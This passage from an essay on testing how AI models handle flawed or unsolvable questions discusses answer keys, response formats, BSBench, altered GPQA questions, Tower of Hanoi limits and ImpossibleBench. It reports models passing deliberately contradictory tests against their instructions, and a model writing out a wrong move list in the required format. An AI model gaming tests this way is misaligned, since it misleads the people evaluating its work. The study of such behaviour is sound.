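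Changing the answer key isn't always enough. One of their printed questions asks the model to confirm Legendre's conjecture, that there is always a prime number between two consecutive square numbers. Every option except "I don't know" is plainly false, such as the claim that the only prime between 16 and 25 is 24. If someone proves the conjecture, a model that has learned of the proof can't honestly choose "I don't know", so the evaluator would have to add the true answer to the options.

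Noever and McKee concede that a problem can be unsolvable for its time without being inherently unsolvable, and give the example of asking a machine in the 1920s to explain quantum behaviour. They use a single answer key for both, and their source lists mix several kinds of problem. For an undecidable problem, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can handle every case, so the right response is "no such algorithm exists", which is much more informative than "I don't know". The lists also include NP-complete problems, which computers can solve, though nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

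These kinds of question need separate keys:

| Kind of question | Example | Right response | Can the key expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed as written | Maya buys "some boxes" | The number of boxes is missing | No, unless someone rewrites the question |
| Proved impossible | Six pairs and a three-person boat | No solution exists | No |
| Unsolved | Legendre's conjecture in 2024 | Nobody has proved or disproved it | Yes |
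| Not yet built | A muon collider in 2024 | Nobody has built one | Yes |

For the last two kinds, the evaluator should record when she last checked that the problem was still open and take account of when the model's training data ends. Suppose the Riemann hypothesis were proved after mid-2026. If a model trained on text up to mid-2026 had no web access and answered that the hypothesis was unproved, its answer would be out of date but would accurately reflect its training data. A model with web access could have looked for the proof. For a test of honesty, it makes sense to grade the first model against what people knew when its training data ended and the second against what they know on the day of the test.

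### When the format leaves no room for the right response

Noever and McKee also print the reasoning of a model that got the muon collider question wrong. The model rejected the option keyed as correct, "I don't know", with the words "C is not an answer at all", and then chose a false statement about quantum entanglement. The cause may have been an error about entanglement or an assumption that the choice had to look like an answer.

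To separate these possibilities, let *d* be the share of flawed questions in which a model detects the flaw, and *a* the share of those cases in which it then rejects the question. If it never rejects a question for any other reason, its rejection rate is

$$U = d \times a$$

If the answer format accepts only a number, *a* falls towards zero, and so does the rejection rate, even if the model detects every flaw.

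The response format in *BSBench* (Erziev, 2025) allowed models to reject a request, but the prompt discouraged it. The benchmark has 40 impossible requests, such as drawing a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8. The prompt told the model to solve the task "without any more clarification in one go" and to end with a line beginning "Final answer". A judge model decided whether the response clearly said that the request was impossible. All the models often failed to say so. A longer prompt that described the model as a capable agent made little difference. Erziev tried no prompt that invited objections, so we can't tell how many of the failures came from the instruction to solve the task without clarification.

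Several of BSBench's supposedly impossible requests also turned out to be possible, and Erziev had to rewrite them. Another two are impossible only with current technology, including one to recover an unusual piece of text from its SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The labels on these two need a date, as labels on unsolved problems do.

Erziev then altered GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, in two ways. In one version, the phrase "This is a sample answer" replaced the correct option. A model could then object only by ignoring the instruction to choose a letter, and very few did. On one question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that option B was the closest but still not accurate and that the question or its answers might contain an error, then answered B. Erziev counted such replies as failures because the grading program found a letter. That rule is reasonable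 if software will use the letter, but it is a poor measure of how often the model noticed that the right answer was missing.

In the other version, the replacement was "There is no correct answer", so the model could object and still follow the format. Scores were around 50% lower on average than on the original questions. This drop is better evidence of a weakness in the models, since the right response was available. Still, a model that works out an answer and doesn't find it listed may pick the closest number, as people do when they suspect a rounding error.

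A format can also rule out the right answer to a solvable problem. Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, and the Apple researchers asked for the complete list but allowed at most 64,000 tokens per response. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move, so a solution for 12 disks fits in about 41,000 tokens, but one for 13 disks needs about 82,000. When he instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they did very well, though he ran too few trials to give firm figures.

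However, the length limit explains only the failures on the largest puzzles. Most models in the Apple study failed before nine disks, far below the limit. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, it still failed on puzzles with about eight or more disks.

When Chan reran the puzzle with nine or more disks, he also noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet said writing out the moves would take too many tokens, described the correct method, and then gave a wrong list of moves in the required format. A program that reads only the list would record a failure to solve the puzzle and miss that the model had declined to work through the moves.

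An evaluator can also rule out the right response by promising that an answer exists. Suppose the prompt for the pencil problem says, "This question has exactly one answer, a whole number." A sensible reader who believes this will suspect that a number was left out by mistake and may fill in a likely one, such as 3. The test then measures how much the model trusts the evaluator as well as whether it can detect the gap. This may be useful to measure, because users sometimes insist that a faulty question is fine, but it is a different test from one in which the model is free to object.

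### Stricter instructions and a way to stop

Programming tests show how much it can matter whether a model is allowed to say that a task is unsolvable. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took coding tasks with a written description and automatic tests, changed the tests to contradict the description, and told the models to follow the description. No program that follows the description can pass the altered tests, so every pass violates the instructions and the ideal pass rate is 0%. This is another meaning of "pass rate", and here a higher one is worse.

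They also checked that the tasks were impossible. For the tasks based on repairs to real software, they ran the altered tests on the original correct repair and on the unrepaired program, and dropped the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed expected result and 3.4% of those with an added contradictory test. They couldn't run the check on a second set of tasks, based on short competition problems, because it had no standard solutions.

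The table shows how often three models passed the tasks with contradictory tests. The looser instructions were essentially to implement the description and leave the tests alone. The stricter ones were to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if the model found a flaw, and not to force the program to pass. For the last column, the researchers added a phrase the model could submit to end the task and hand it to a person.

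| Tasks | Model | Looser instructions | Stricter instructions | Stricter, with a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| Software repairs | o3 | not reported | 49% | 12% |
| Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | a much smaller drop |
| Competition problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | not reported |
| Competition problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% | not reported |

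On the competition problems, changing the wording of the instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's violations and made no significant difference to scores on the original, possible tasks. On the software repairs, the same kind of change reduced violations by only 12 points. The type of task was not the only difference between the two sets, since the models had tools only for the repairs.

The fall from 54% to 9% is less surprising given that the software around GPT-5 didn't let it stop, even though the stricter instructions had already told it to stop if it found a flawed test. The software reported each failed submission and kept the task going for a fixed number of turns. GPT-5 could still have behaved honestly by submitting a correct program and accepting that it would fail, so being unable to stop doesn't excuse the violations. But evaluators who quote the 54% should say that it describes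 a model under repeated pressure to pass.

Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across all the models from 33% to 38% on the contradictory tests and from 80% to 83% on the original tasks.

Giving models a way to stop also reduced performance on the original tasks, since a model can give up on a task it could have finished. Zhong and colleagues describe this loss as relatively small and recommend offering a way to stop. Claude Opus 4.1 benefited only slightly, so permission to stop doesn't alone fix the problem in every model.

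### Permission or a hint?

The main reason to name "unsolvable" as an allowed answer is fairness. Nearly every test question has an answer, and a model that has learned this may treat an odd question as a typo. It shouldn't lose points for not giving an answer it had no reason to think was allowed. Naming the option also makes grading more reliable, because the grader can look for one word instead of interpreting a paragraph.

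Giving the model the option to call a question unsolvable also hints that some questions may be. The model may then check the questions more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or reject more of them without checking. The large gains from extra sentences in ReliableMath, from a system prompt in AbstentionBench and from a "flawed" status in the engineering study could come from the permission, the hint or both.

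Evaluators could weaken the hint by offering the option in every test, including tests with no flawed questions. Its presence would then not indicate whether a particular test had flawed questions. The tests would still differ from ordinary use, where most people offer no such option.

To measure the hint, an evaluator should compare two prompts that both allow a rejection, only one of which mentions it. Here are invented results for one model on 100 twin pairs, with a third prompt that demands a number:

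| Prompt | Flawed twins rejected | Flaw stated anywhere in the reply | Sound twins rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer with a whole number." | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| "Answer in whatever form you like." | 30 | 40 | 1 |
| "Answer in whatever form you like. If the question can't be answered, write 'unsolvable'." | 65 | 70 | 6 |

Permission accounts for the 30-point difference between the first two prompts, and the hint accounts for the 35-point difference between the second and third. An evaluator who compared only the first and third would see a 65-point gain but couldn't tell how much came from each.

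The other columns help explain the 35 points. The model stated the flaw in 30 more replies when the prompt mentioned "unsolvable", so the hint mostly led it to find flaws it would otherwise have missed. If it had stated 70 flaws under both prompts, the hint would only have changed how it reported them. The model also rejected five more sound questions with the hint. If that number had also risen by 35, the hint would have made the model more likely to reject any question, but no better at telling sound questions from flawed ones.

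The evaluator should ask each question in a fresh conversation, so that an earlier mention of "unsolvable" can't affect the answer, and should alternate the prompts over the same few days. In the engineering study, Claude Opus 5's rejections fell by about half between runs with the same prompt, a drop large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a new prompt.
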